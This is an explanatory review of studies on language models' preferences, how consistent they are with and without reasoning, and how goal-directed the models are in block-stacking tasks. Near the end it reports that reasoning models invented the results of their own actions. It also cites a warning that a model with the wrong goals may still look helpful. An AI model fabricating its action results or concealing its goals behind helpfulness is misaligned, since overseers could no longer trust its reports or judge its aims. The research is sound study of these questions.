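Forced choices may also make preferences look more complete than they are. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first, though it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average over both orders. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "depends" or "equal" when values conflicted in concrete scenarios. Many models often did, which suggests that they had no clear overall ranking.

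Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose tasks and then perform them. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. They also chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. The paper argues that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, but people dislike tedious work too, so the models may have learned some of the preferences by imitating people. Each model gave its choice on the first line of its response. Because the 20 included both reasoning models and ordinary ones, the overall trend doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

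### The same choices with and without reasoning

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made that comparison directly in *Incoherent Values?*. They reasoned that a model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A set of seven results passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90% would fail because the rate drops from 50 to 48.

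The table gives the percentage of sets that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Every model passed more often with reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning passed more often than the largest without it. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning makes a model's preferences more consistent. Consistency did not rise steadily with size, contrary to what *Utility Engineering* would suggest. Even with reasoning, between a quarter and two-fifths of the sets contained a reversal.

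The test's weakness is that flat results also pass. Half of the comparisons reversed the order of the options, so a model that always chose the first option would win 50% of the time with every version and pass every set. Reasoning can strengthen such habits, making behaviour more consistent without making it serve an aim. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices. Asking them to reason first generally made their choices more predictable, but three became much more biased towards one position, and the fourth switched to favouring the other. The bias estimate for Llama 3.1, for example, rose from 0.17 to 2.63. These models are far smaller than current leading ones, so GPT-5.4 may not share the problem.

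Ajayi and colleagues also changed the prompt when they turned reasoning on, so some of the gain could come from the new wording. They did not separate reflection from the rest of the reasoning either. A model might choose more consistently just because it wrote down the relevant differences between two outcomes, without reconsidering a choice.

Judgments of fact show a similar partial improvement. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), Qwen3 models estimated quantities for individual items and judged which of two items had the larger quantity. With reasoning, their judgments matched their own estimates more often, but not always. Their estimates sometimes changed with the prompt, and they sometimes relied on a rule of thumb instead of comparing the numbers.

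### Using an ability for a goal

A model can have consistent preferences and still make little effort to achieve a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources for a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

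Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skills. If it builds towers of 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the two. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic by testing each part of a task separately, such as measuring a single block with an unreliable ruler. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging them to "really go for it" helped only a little.

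The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so goal-directedness looks like a fairly general trait, but the evidence is limited because every task involved stacking blocks. By contrast, the models' rankings on Anthropic's two tests of agents facing obstacles were unrelated to each other. The goal-directedness score also covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model could score well for other reasons. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns, a system with the wrong goals may still be helpful because being helpful serves those goals.

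The models could reason in writing before every action, but this didn't always improve what they did. After measuring each block once, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements but would proceed for now. It then built a poor tower using the inaccurate measurements. This reflection was performative, because the model identified a better strategy and didn't use it. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the results of their own actions, which made a systematic comparison difficult.
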